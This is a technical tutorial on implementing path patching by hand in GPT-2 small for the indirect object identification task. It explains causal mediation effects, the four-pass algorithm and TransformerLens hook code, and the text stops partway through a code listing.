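# Implementing path patching by hand in GPT-2 small, and the errors students make

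## GPT-2 small, the indirect object task and activation patching

Path patching measures how strongly one part of a neural network affects another through the direct connection between them. It extends a simpler technique, activation patching, and belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations of its internal components. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to work out how GPT-2 small, a small language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Students generally learn the method by rebuilding that experiment, and their code can run without an error message while measuring the wrong thing.

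OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and it is outdated by the standards of 2026. Teachers still use it because its weights never change, it runs on a laptop, and researchers have described its behaviour on this task in unusual detail. Northeastern University's *Week 8*, a course page on circuits, takes the task as its main case study. Students can check their results against the measurements from 2022, since a correct program run on the same kind of sentence should produce similar values. The findings may not all carry over to other models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, Wang and colleagues also found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names.

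### The model

GPT-2 small takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns, at every position, a score called a logit for each token that might come next. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them.

Between input and output the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers at each position, the residual stream. The stream begins as the sum of two embeddings, one for the token and one for its position. Twelve layers then add to it in turn. Each layer holds twelve attention heads and, after them, one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. If x is the stream that enters a layer, the layer computes

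```
mid    = x + head_0(x) + head_1(x) + ... + head_11(x)
next_x = mid + MLP(mid)
```

and passes next_x on. No component erases what an earlier one wrote. The stream at the end is therefore a running sum: the embeddings, the outputs of 144 heads, the outputs of 12 MLPs and some constant bias terms. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts that sum into logits. One complication is LayerNorm, a step that rescales the stream before each component reads it, so that a component's contribution depends a little on everything else in the sum.

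An attention head moves information from one position to another. At every position it computes three vectors of 64 numbers from the stream: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights, and an output matrix expands the average from 64 numbers to 768, which the head adds to the stream at the current position. An earlier component can therefore influence a head through the query, which affects how the current position's attention is distributed, through the keys, which affect how much attention each position receives, and through the values, which affect what information the head moves.

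An MLP cannot move information between positions. At the token "store", for example, it reads and writes only the residual stream at "store". The task depends on carrying a name from early in the sentence to its end, so Wang and colleagues concentrated on the heads. They also tested the MLPs by replacing their outputs with averages. Doing this to any single MLP after the first did little harm, but doing it to all eleven of these MLPs at once made the model prefer the wrong name. A description of the task in terms of heads alone is therefore incomplete, even though the heads move the information between positions.

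Heads are usually named by their layer and their index within that layer, both counted from zero and separated by a dot. Head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. Some notebooks write it as L9H6.

### The task and its measure

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. An opening clause introduces two people, a main clause repeats one of them as the giver, and the right continuation is the other one, the indirect object. In the sentence about Mary and John, five positions matter:

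| Position | Token | Index |
|---|---|---|
| IO, the indirect object | Mary | 1 |
| S1, the subject's first mention | John | 3 |
| S1+1, the token after it | went | 4 |
| S2, the subject's second mention | John | 9 |
| END, the last token | to | 13 |

The indices start at zero and exclude the start-of-text token that many programs add, which would raise each index by one. They also apply only to this sentence. Wang and colleagues generated their data from 15 templates, each with two versions, one for each order of the first two names. With "John and Mary" in place of "Mary and John", S1 comes before IO, and S1+1 is the word "and".

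They measure success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name at END. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked notebook for TransformerLens, the library many students use for this exercise, explains the choice. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little on its own, but the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. On one sentence of this type, the notebook reports a logit of 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John". The difference is 2.74, and e to the power 2.74 is about 15, which matches the ratio of the two probabilities, 70% and 4.5%. Taking the difference also helps separate the choice between the two names from what other parts of the model handle, such as whether a name should come next at all or whether "the" is a better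 prediction.

Over 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name over the repeated one. The model ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time and gave it an average probability of 49%. The eight prompts in the notebook average 3.55, but they range from 1.72 to 5.77, so the close agreement is partly luck. A student who tests only a few sentences is unlikely to get a mean of 3.56.

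### The ABC prompts

To find out what a head contributes, an experimenter replaces its normal output. Wang and colleagues took the replacement values from a second set of sentences. They had found that setting the output to zero gave noisy results, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant. Each original prompt has a partner from the same template with three unrelated names, for example "When Sarah and Tom went to the store, James gave a drink to". These are called ABC prompts because their names follow the pattern A, B, C.

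In an ABC prompt no name occurs twice, so a head that detects repetition has nothing to detect, and no single continuation is correct. The grammar is unchanged, so the token at the S2 position is still a name and the subject of "gave", and a recipient should still follow the last token. Replacing a head's output on the original prompt with its output on the ABC prompt therefore removes the information about repetition but keeps the information that this position holds a name or that a recipient comes next. Another IOI sentence with different names would be a worse source because it also repeats its subject, so the patch would carry over the evidence of repetition.

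The ABC prompt removes both the repetition and the names Mary and John, so a drop in the logit difference after a patch can come from either change.

Results also depend on which prompts supply the replacement values. The TransformerLens notebook changes only the second subject, so that "John gave" becomes "Mary gave" and the correct answer flips. The logit difference on those altered prompts is −3.55 when scored by the original answers. Activations patched from them carry evidence for the wrong name, while activations from ABC prompts carry evidence for neither. Students who mix tutorials make the mistake of comparing effect sizes from the two designs.

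### The circuit in outline

Wang and colleagues describe the model's method in three steps. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others pass this on to END, where it turns attention away from the repeated name. A last group, attending from END to the names, then lands mostly on the remaining one and copies it to the output. The full circuit, meaning the subset of components that accounts for the behaviour, has 26 heads in seven classes:

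| Class | Writes at | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | S1+1 | S1 | copies information about the subject one token to the right |
| Duplicate Token | S2 | S1 | signals that the subject is a repeat, and where it stood first |
| Induction | S2 | S1+1 | gives the same signal by way of the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | END | S2 | carries the signal to END and steers the Name Movers away from the subject |
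| Name Mover | END | IO | copies the name it attends to into the output |
| Negative Name Mover | END | IO | does the reverse, lowering the score of the name |
| Backup Name Mover | END | varies | takes over when the Name Movers are knocked out |

The S-Inhibition heads act on the Name Movers' queries. Northeastern University's page uses keys in its example of how earlier heads steer the Name Movers, so a student who follows it will test the wrong input. Wang and colleagues chose to test the queries partly because the indirect object comes so early in the sentence that its key can hold little information about which name will later repeat. Their experiment on the queries then showed a large effect.

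Nobody has established why the model contains heads that work against the right answer, though Wang and colleagues speculate that they protect against confident mistakes. The researchers found the Backup Name Movers when they knocked out all the Name Movers together and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Components that change their behaviour when others are knocked out make any experiment of this kind harder to interpret.

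### Caches, hooks and activation patching

Patching is implemented with a cache and hooks. A cache stores the activations from one forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to logits. A hook is a function that runs when the forward pass reaches a named point. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a hook receives the activation at that point and can read it or replace it by returning another tensor of the same shape.

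Activation patching combines them by storing the activations from one prompt, running the model on another, and substituting the stored value at a single point. The code below does this for one head, using stored activations from the ABC prompts. It assumes that `orig_tokens` and `abc_tokens` hold matched batches of prompts and that `io_ids` and `s_ids` hold the token IDs of the two names.

```python
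import torch
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()

def logit_diff(logits):
    last, rows = logits[:, -1], torch.arange(len(logits))
    return (last[rows, io_ids] - last[rows, s_ids]).mean()

orig_logits = model(orig_tokens)
_, abc_cache = model.run_with_cache(abc_tokens)
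name = f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_z"    # batch, position, head, 64

def patch_head(z, hook):
    z = z.clone()
    z[:, :, head, :] = abc_cache[name][:, :, head, :]
    return z

patched = model.run_with_hooks(orig_tokens, fwd_hooks=[(name, patch_head)])
effect = logit_diff(patched) - logit_diff(orig_logits)
```

The activation `z` is the 64-number weighted average that the head computes just before the output matrix is applied. That matrix is fixed, so replacing `z` replaces what the head writes to the residual stream. The patch copies position 9 to position 9, so the two prompts must line up token by token. Wang and colleagues used only one-token names, places and objects for this reason. Using index −1 for the last token also assumes that the prompts have equal length.

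The final colon in `z[:, :, head, :]` is worth keeping, although it looks redundant. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists some attention activations with a separate axis for heads and others as one block of 768 numbers. On a block of 768, the four-part index raises an error, whereas the shorter `z[:, :, head]` would silently overwrite one of the 768 numbers.

Older tutorials load the model with the HookedTransformer class. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced its replacement, TransformerBridge, in April 2026, but the older code still runs. TransformerBridge keeps the original weights, while HookedTransformer by default rearranges them, which changes some internal activations but not the predictions. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode` restores the old processing. All caches in an experiment should come from a model loaded the same way.

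Sources also differ on the direction of patching. Wang and colleagues run the model on the original prompt and insert ABC activations, so patching an important head lowers the logit difference. The TransformerLens documentation defines activation patching as inserting activations from the correct run into the corrupted one, so patching an important head raises the logit difference.

### What activation patching cannot separate

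After the patch, the model recomputes everything downstream of it, so the result is the head's total effect on the output through all paths, which is often what one wants to know. Wang and colleagues used activation patching to study what the S-Inhibition heads transmit. They replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the position of S1, the identity of the repeated name, or both were altered. The logit difference was close to 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, with each signal scored 1 when intact and −1 when inverted, so position matters more. In the TransformerLens notebook, patching the whole stream one layer and one position at a time shows that the decisive information is at S2 in the early layers and moves to END around layers 7 and 8.

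None of this shows which later components use a head's output. Suppose that patching a head in layer 3 at S2 lowers the logit difference by a third. Every later component reads from the residual stream that the head writes to, so the change might have mattered at any of 288 head inputs (three for each of the 96 heads in layers 4 to 11), in the MLPs, or through the direct route to the logits. Activation patching measures only the combined effect of all these routes.

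In the notebook, patching heads one by one identifies a Duplicate Token head in layer 3 and Induction heads in layers 5 and 6 as important, all acting at S2. According to the notebook, both kinds of head write directly to the S-Inhibition heads and do not feed each other. A student could wrongly infer from the layer order that the Duplicate Token head feeds the Induction heads, and the patching scores would look much the same if it did.

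The notebook also patches a head's values and its attention pattern separately. The results show that the S-Inhibition heads depend mainly on their values and the Name Movers on their attention patterns. This narrows down which input of the receiving head matters, but the information could have come from any head in an earlier layer. To find which one, an experimenter has to change one earlier head, let the change reach that one input, and block it from reaching the model's output through any other head.

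## Direct, mediated and total effects

Letting a change through on one route while blocking the others is an old problem in statistics. A birth-control pill may promote thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which promote thrombosis. A trial that compares women on the pill with women off it measures only the net effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses this example to explain causal mediation analysis, the study of how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. The paper first appeared in 2001, and later authors cite it under either year.

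In epidemiology, *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) had already defined the "pure direct effect" as the effect a treatment would have if the mediator kept the value it takes without the treatment. Pearl adopted the definition and renamed it the "natural direct effect", as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts. In medicine, even a randomized crossover trial, in which every patient takes both treatments in turn, cannot separate the direct effect from the indirect effect without special assumptions.

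A neural network is easier to study, because an experimenter can run the same prompt as often as needed and set any internal value by hand. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this control to bring mediation analysis to language models. Wang and colleagues present path patching as a generalization of that work.

### Each effect as a difference between two runs

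Let `a` be the sender's output on the original prompt and `a'` its output on the ABC prompt. Let `b` stand for the outputs of the later heads that might pass the sender's influence on, and `b(a)` for the values they take on the original prompt when the sender's output is `a`. If `y` is the logit difference, then

```
total    = y(a', b(a')) - y(a, b(a))
direct   = y(a', b(a))  - y(a, b(a))
mediated = y(a,  b(a')) - y(a, b(a))
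```

Each effect is the result of an edited run minus the result of the unedited run. Activation patching measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter patches the sender and freezes the later heads. To measure the mediated effect, the experimenter keeps the sender's original output and gives the later heads the values they would have had if the sender had changed.

Those values, `b(a')`, must come from an extra run on the original prompt with only the sender patched. The ABC cache is already in memory, but it can't replace this run. Every component has different input on the ABC prompt, so the cached values also contain changes that the sender did not cause.

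With these definitions, a negative number means the sender was helping the model. Some sources, such as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), instead subtract the patched result from the unedited one, which makes a helpful component's score positive. Vig and colleagues also divide the difference by the unedited result. When they changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" rose from about 0.14 to 13.1. They report the proportional increase, 92.6, as the total effect.

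The names can also mislead, because the same number is an indirect effect if the prompt is treated as the cause and a total effect if the component's output is. Vig and colleagues treat the edit to the text as the cause and the model component as the mediator. Their "indirect effect" of a component is therefore the change in the model's output when only that component takes its value from the edited text and everything after it is recomputed. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) lists activation patching as one of several names for this computation.

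### A worked example

The three effects are easiest to see in a model with one number in place of each vector. The sender's output `a` goes from 2 to 0, one later head computes `b` from `a`, and the model's output `y` depends on both `a` and `b`.

| Case | b | y | Unedited y | Total | Direct | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.5a | a + b | 5 | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| Product | 1.5a | ab | 6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
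| Compensation | 2 − a | a + b | 2 | 0 | −2 | +2 |

This function reproduces the table:

```python
def effects(b_of, y_of, a_orig=2, a_new=0):
    b_orig, b_new = b_of(a_orig), b_of(a_new)
    base = y_of(a_orig, b_orig)
    return (y_of(a_new,  b_new)  - base,    # total
            y_of(a_new,  b_orig) - base,    # direct
            y_of(a_orig, b_new)  - base)    # mediated

effects(lambda a: 1.5 * a, lambda a, b: a + b)    # (-5.0, -2.0, -3.0)
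```

In the sum, `b` starts at 3 and `y` at 5. Patching the sender `a` from 2 to 0 and recomputing takes both `b` and `y` to 0, a total effect of −5 on `y`. If we patch `a` but freeze `b` at 3, `y` falls only to 3, a direct effect of −2. If `a` stays at 2 and `b` drops to 0, `y` falls to 2, a mediated effect of −3. The direct and mediated effects add up to the total.

In the product, the direct and mediated effects do not add up to the total effect. Setting either factor to zero takes the output from 6 to 0, so each effect is −6 and their sum is −12, twice the total. Products like this occur in GPT-2, where every head multiplies attention weights by values. By Pearl's exact relation, which holds for any model, the total effect equals the direct effect minus the mediated effect of the reverse change. In the reverse change `a` starts at 0, and raising `b` to 3 while `a` stays at 0 leaves the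 product at 0. The relation therefore gives −6 − 0 = −6. In a linear model, the mediated effect of the reverse change has the same size as the original mediated effect and the opposite sign, so subtracting it is the same as adding the original.

*Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) sets out two ways to make the direct and indirect effects sum to the total. One measures the direct effect with the mediator at its original value and assigns the remainder to the indirect effect. The other measures the direct effect with the mediator at its new value. For the product, the first gives a direct effect of −6 and an indirect effect of 0, and the second swaps these values. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) follows the first convention and obtains the indirect effect by subtracting the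 direct effect from the total. A student who does the same cannot test the code by checking that the two effects sum to the total, because the subtraction guarantees that they do.

The direction of the patch matters too. If `a` goes from 0 to 2 instead, the product rises from 0 to 6, but the direct and mediated effects are both 0. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this asymmetry for an AND gate, a component that needs two inputs at once. Inserting corrupted activations into a normal run reveals both inputs, but inserting normal activations into a corrupted run one at a time reveals neither.

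Only measurement can show how far a real model departs from additivity. Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects through GPT-2's attention heads roughly summed to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear. The summed effects of changing heads individually also came within about 11% of the effect of changing all heads together. For neurons in GPT-2 small, however, the individual effects summed to 4.0, while changing all neurons together had an effect of 112.3.

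### Compensation and the Backup Name Mover Heads

In the compensation case, the later head exactly makes up for what the sender loses. When `a` falls from 2 to 0, `b` rises from 0 to 2 and `y` stays at 2. Activation patching gives a score of 0, so a student would rule out the sender even though it had been supplying the whole output. Freezing `b` reveals the direct effect of −2.

Something similar happens with the Name Movers. Using path patching with the other heads frozen, Wang and colleagues found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had the direct effects that increased the logit difference most. Yet knocking out all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the other heads' effects changed. A second round of path patching on the damaged model showed that heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors. The Negative Name Movers also reduced the logit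 difference less, and one of them, 10.7, now increased it.

The eight Backup Name Movers are a loosely defined class. They are the heads that passed a 2% threshold after the knockout and did not already belong to another class, and Wang and colleagues call this cut-off arbitrary. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like Name Movers, and the rest are a mixed group. The knockout cannot change the output of 9.0 or 9.7, because heads in layer 9 read the residual stream before any Name Mover has written to it. Any change in the measured effects of these two heads must therefore come from the later MLPs or the final LayerNorm. Wang and colleagues suspect that the compensation comes from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but they do not claim to know the reason or the mechanism.

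Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to an OR gate, where either component is enough. They add that the compensation is usually partial, and cite work in which it replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. In the scalar model, this is `b = 2 - 0.7a`, with a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of −0.6, so activation patching would still detect the sender but understate its contribution. The 5% from the Name Mover experiment is a share of the model's whole logit difference, not of the Name Movers' contribution, so it can't be compared directly with the 70%.

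### What counts as direct

The definitions don't specify which components belong to `b`, and the direct effect depends on that choice. Suppose an MLP between the sender and the later head computes `m = 0.5a`, the head computes `b = a + m`, and the output is `y = a + m + b`. With `a` at 2, `m` is 1, `b` is 3 and `y` is 6. Patching the sender to 0 and freezing only the head gives `y = 3`, a direct effect of −3. Freezing the MLP as well gives `y = 4`, a direct effect of −2. Both calculations are valid, but the first includes the route through the MLP in the direct effect, while the second treats it as mediated.

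Wang and colleagues take the first option. They freeze the other heads but recompute the MLPs, so a "direct" path from one head to another may pass through any of the MLPs between them. A path patching score measures the combined effect of all these routes. MLPs 9, 10 and 11 lie between head 9.9 and the logits, and a signal can pass through or skip each one, which makes eight routes. Eight MLPs lie between head 0.1, a Duplicate Token head, and the values of head 8.6, so there are 256 routes.

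Other implementations freeze more components. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) describes path patching as freezing every component off the tested path. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* measures the direct effect by swapping a component's contribution just before the final LayerNorm, which also excludes effects that pass through the MLPs. If a student's direct effects differ from published ones, the two implementations may freeze different components.

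### Edges and paths

*How To Do Patching Fast*, a post introducing a software library called AutoCircuit, gives the narrower intervention a name of its own, edge patching. An edge is the connection from one component's output to another component's input with nothing in between. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the experimenter can patch an edge by replacing one term in what the receiver reads:

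```
receiver_input = receiver_input - sender_current + sender_abc
```

The subtraction happens before the receiver's LayerNorm, and no other component receives the change. Doing this for every edge that leaves a head is the same as activation patching that head. This subtraction shortcut does not work for Wang and colleagues' direct paths, because the MLPs' response to the changed sender can only be found by recomputing the MLPs. Their algorithm therefore needs an additional forward pass.

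The terminology has not settled, so a description of what an experiment freezes is a better guide than the experiment's name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines path patching as replacing the activation along a single edge, which AutoCircuit calls edge patching.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give a definition that covers all these cases. They treat a hypothesis as a claim that some set of paths from input to output matters and the remaining paths do not. Their small example is a network with two layers and skip connections:

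```
A(x) = f0(x) + x
G(x) = f1(A(x)) + A(x)
```

The input reaches the output by four paths. To control them separately, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy every part of the computation that has more than one consumer, so that each path gets an input of its own:

```
G(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0
```

When all four inputs are equal, this is the original network. To test the claim that `f1` makes no use of `f0`'s output, the experimenter changes only `x3`. Suppose `f0` doubles its input, `f1` squares its input, and the input goes from 2 to 0. The original output is 6² + 6 = 42. Changing only `x3` gives 2² + 6 = 10, so the claim is false. Patching the whole of `f0` also changes `x1` and gives 2² + 2 = 6, which combines the effect through `f1` with the effect that bypasses it.

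Wang and colleagues patch the path of interest and look for a drop, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues patch the paths that are unimportant under the hypothesis and predict that the output will stay the same. They score a hypothesis by how much of the behaviour it explains. The score is 100% if patching these paths changes nothing, and 0% if the hypothesis does as badly as a baseline in which no paths matter.

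In a two-layer model without MLPs, one hypothesis was that the induction heads' values depend only on the token at the attended position, and that this token's information reaches them directly through the residual stream. This explained 64.1% of the effect. A second hypothesis, which also allowed the information to arrive through the first layer's heads, explained 86.2%, so that route accounted for much of what the first hypothesis had missed.

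This framework also covers paths that compensate for each other. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues discuss a network in which one path carries the input and another carries roughly its negative. Each path matters when tested alone, but the two together do not, so importance belongs to sets of paths and cannot always be divided among the individual paths. Effects can also cancel across prompts, when a patch raises the score on some and lowers it on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore measure the size of the change on each prompt before averaging.

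Some hypotheses need paths and cannot be written in terms of edges. *How To Do Patching Fast* gives an example with two heads in layer 0, one MLP, and two heads in layer 1:

```
head 0.0 -> MLP -> head 1.0
head 0.1 -> MLP -> head 1.1
```

To patch only the paths 0.0 → MLP → 1.0 and 0.1 → MLP → 1.1, we need two versions of the MLP's output. Head 1.0 should receive the version computed with head 0.0 changed, and head 1.1 the version computed with head 0.1 changed. Patching the edges into the MLP instead produces a single output that mixes both changes, so the change to head 0.0 also reaches head 1.1. Copying the MLP solves this, but in general the number of copies grows exponentially with the number of layers.

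Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, isolate single complete paths from the embeddings to the logits. They point out that edge patching and existing forms of path patching change sets of paths that share edges. Their method recovered the known circuit on the indirect object task.

### Mediation and amplification

Direct effects help distinguish two arrangements that activation patching can confuse. In mediation, component A affects the output C only through component B. In amplification, A affects C directly, and B also reads A's output and strengthens the result. B may also weaken it, which Heimersheim and Nanda call calibration. Patching A or B changes the output in either arrangement, so both components look important and B appears to depend on A.

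The sum in the table is an example of amplification, with a total effect of −5 and a direct effect of −2. A mediated version with the same total effect would have `b = 2.5a` and `y = b`. Patching the sender still lowers the output by 5, but with `b` frozen the output doesn't change, so the direct effect is 0.

The indirect object circuit contains both arrangements. The effect of the S-Inhibition heads is largely mediated by the Name Movers' queries. The Name Movers write to the output directly. Wang and colleagues also report that the outputs of the Negative Name Movers depend on the Name Movers, which fits calibration. This dependence would also help explain why the negative heads weakened when the Name Movers were knocked out. A head can have both direct and mediated effects, and after the knockout the S-Inhibition heads were among those with a helpful direct effect on the logits.

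### A sender-to-receiver score is still read at the logits

The score for a path from one head to another measures the effect on the model's output, not how much the receiving head changed. When Wang and colleagues patch the path from an S-Inhibition head to the Name Movers' queries, they put the altered queries into the model, recompute everything after them, and record the logit difference. The score therefore includes everything the later layers do in response. Wang and colleagues accordingly describe the same experiment as measuring a direct effect on the queries and an indirect effect on the logits.

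A small score can therefore come from a strong connection. If the patch lowers the receiver's contribution to the logit difference by 2 and later heads restore 1.4, the score is −0.6. Scores for different receivers are also hard to compare, because the same change in a query matters more in a head with a large influence on the output. The score excludes the effects of later components only when the receiver is the final residual stream, and even then it includes the last LayerNorm and the unembedding.

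To study the connection itself, a student can measure the effect on the receiver. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using a Name Mover's attention to the indirect object as the metric. Wang and colleagues measured something similar after patching the paths from all four S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) to the Name Movers' queries. The Name Movers' attention shifted from the indirect object towards the first mention of the subject, which is direct evidence that the S-Inhibition heads influence where the Name Movers attend.

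## The path patching algorithm, step by step

Scoring one path, such as the path from head 8.6 to the Name Movers' queries, takes four forward passes. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues label them A to D:

- **Pass A** runs the model on the ABC prompt and caches the output of every head.
- **Pass B** does the same on the original prompt.
- **Pass C** runs the original prompt again with the sender patched and every other head frozen. The MLPs and LayerNorms recompute as usual. The experimenter records what each receiver computes under these conditions.
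- **Pass D** runs the original prompt once more and overwrites only the receivers, using the values recorded in pass C. Everything after them recomputes, and the experimenter reads the logit difference at the end.

### A trace with small numbers

This example uses a model with one number in place of each vector. The sender writes `a`, an MLP computes `p = 0.5a`, and a head in between computes `m = a`. The receiver is the query of a later head, `q = a + p + m`. The later head writes `2q`, and the model's output is `y = a + p + m + 2q`. The value of `a` is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the ABC prompt, which is all pass A needs to supply.

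| Pass | a | p | m | q | Later head writes | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 0 (patched) | 0 | 2 (frozen) | 2 (recorded) | 10 (frozen) | 12 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 (overwritten) | 4 | 9 |

The effect of the path is 9 − 15 = −6. In pass C the later head computes a query of 2 but still writes 10, because freezing replaces a head's output after the head has computed its query. One run can therefore both freeze a head and record its input. In pass D the sender is back at 2, so the patch enters only through the query.

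### What each pass is for

Pass A supplies the sender's replacement value. Without it, the experimenter would have only a cruder replacement, such as zero.

Pass B supplies the frozen values and the baseline score. If the experimenter skips the freezing in the example, `m` falls to 0 in pass C, the recorded query is 0, and pass D gives `y = 5`. The effect becomes −10 instead of −6, and the extra −4 comes from the route through the head in between. In GPT-2 small, the same mistake could make an Induction head such as 5.5 appear to act directly on the Name Movers' queries, when it influences them through the S-Inhibition heads.

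Pass C measures how much of the change in a query is due to one sender. If a student takes the shortcut of copying the Name Movers' queries directly from the ABC cache, the result will be the same whichever sender they meant to test. The TransformerLens function `get_act_patch_attn_head_q_all_pos` makes this kind of replacement, using a head's queries from a run on another prompt.

Pass D lets the changed query take effect. A student who reads the logits after pass C instead gets 12 − 15 = −3 in the example, which is the sender's direct effect on the output, including the route through the MLP. This excludes any effect through the receiver, because the receiver's head still outputs its original 10.

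Wang and colleagues' pseudocode repeats pass C for each receiver, but a single run gives the same values for all of them. Pass C fixes every head's output in advance, so no receiver can affect what another one computes. This matters for the Name Movers because head 10.0 is one layer above 9.6 and 9.9. Pass C records the query of 10.0 while 9.6 and 9.9 write their original outputs. Those outputs change in pass D, but the overwrite keeps the query of 10.0 at its recorded value. Pass D recomputes the key and value of 10.0 at END, so 10.0 can still respond slightly to the other two heads.

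### Hook names and flags

The code below uses the older hook names, as most tutorials do. They work on TransformerBridge after you call `enable_compatibility_mode`. TransformerLens recommends the native names for new code, and Larson lists removing the old ones as a possible change for version 4.0.

| Activation | Older name | Native name | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads' weighted averages | `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` | `blocks.5.attn.o.hook_in` | (batch, pos, 12, 64) or (batch, pos, 768) |
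| Queries | `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` | `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out` | (batch, pos, 12, 64) |
| Keys | `blocks.5.attn.hook_k` | `blocks.5.attn.k.hook_out` | (batch, pos, 12, 64) |
| Values | `blocks.5.attn.hook_v` | `blocks.5.attn.v.hook_out` | (batch, pos, 12, 64) |
| Final residual stream | `blocks.11.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.11.hook_out` | (batch, pos, 768) |

The first row has two shapes because the library's pages differ. An example in TransformerLens' guide to hooks indexes `hook_z` with a separate axis for heads. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026) lists the code for GPT-2's attention layers as of May 2026, and a comment there describes the hook's tensor as flat, with the 12 heads side by side in one block of 768 numbers. The helper `heads` in the code below accepts either shape.

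None of these hooks needs a special setting, though two related ones do. The source code calls `hook_q_input`, which gives each head its own copy of the input to its query, only when `use_split_qkv_input` is on. It computes a separate 768-number output for each head only when `use_attn_result` is on. Path patching needs neither, because the experimenter can overwrite the query directly and replace a head's output through `z`.

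### The shared code

This continues from the earlier activation patching code, which defined `model`, `logit_diff` and the two batches of tokens.

```python
from functools import partial

Z = [f"blocks.{l}.attn.hook_z" for l in range(12)]
Q = [f"blocks.{l}.attn.hook_q" for l in range(12)]

def heads(x):
    # view as (batch, pos, 12, 64), with or without an existing head axis
    return x.view(*x.shape[:2], 12, 64)

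def run(tokens, edits=(), record=()):
    # one forward pass: returns the logits and the recorded activations
    store = {}
    def save(x, hook, name):
        store[name] = x.clone()          # returns None, so x is unchanged
    saves = [(n, partial(save, name=n)) for n in record]
    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=saves + list(edits))
    return logits, store

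_, abc = run(abc_tokens, record=Z)                # pass A
orig_logits, orig = run(orig_tokens, record=Z)    # pass B
base = logit_diff(orig_logits)

def score(logits):
    # change in the mean logit difference, in percent of the original
    return (100 * (logit_diff(logits) - base) / base).item()

def pass_c_hooks(sender):
    layer, head = sender
    hooks = []
    for l in range(12):
        new = orig[Z[l]].clone()                  # freeze all 12 heads
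        if l == layer:                            # then patch the sender
            heads(new)[:, :, head, :] = heads(abc[Z[l]])[:, :, head, :]
        hooks.append((Z[l], lambda z, hook, new=new: new))
    return hooks
```

The library's `run_with_cache` would also work for passes A and B, but by default it keeps every activation in the model. Recording only `z` takes about 110 megabytes for 200 prompts of 15 tokens.

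`heads(new)` returns a view that shares memory with `new`, so assigning to the view also changes `new`. The clone on the line before keeps that assignment from altering the cache. The `new=new` in the last line of the loop gives each layer's hook its own tensor. Without it, all twelve hooks would return the tensor for layer 11.

Freezing the heads in the sender's layer and below changes nothing, because the sender can't affect them and they already run on the original prompt. The code freezes them anyway to avoid a special case. It places no hooks on the MLPs or LayerNorms, so these recompute.

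### From a sender to the final residual stream

```python
def score_to_logits(sender):
    logits, _ = run(orig_tokens, pass_c_hooks(sender))
    return score(logits)

logit_scores = torch.tensor(
    [[score_to_logits((l, h)) for h in range(12)] for l in range(12)])
```

Pass D is unnecessary here because it would produce the same logits as pass C. It would run the original prompt and replace the end of the residual stream with the value from pass C. This would discard everything the earlier layers computed, leaving only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding, which pass C has already applied to the same residual stream.

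Some implementations write the step out, which is also correct. They record `blocks.11.hook_resid_post` in pass C, with shape (batch, pos, 768), and compute `model.unembed(model.ln_final(resid))`.

### From a sender to chosen queries

```python
def score_to_queries(sender, receivers):
    layers = {l for l, _ in receivers}
    _, rec = run(orig_tokens, pass_c_hooks(sender),
                 record=[Q[l] for l in layers])             # pass C

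    def overwrite(q, hook, layer):
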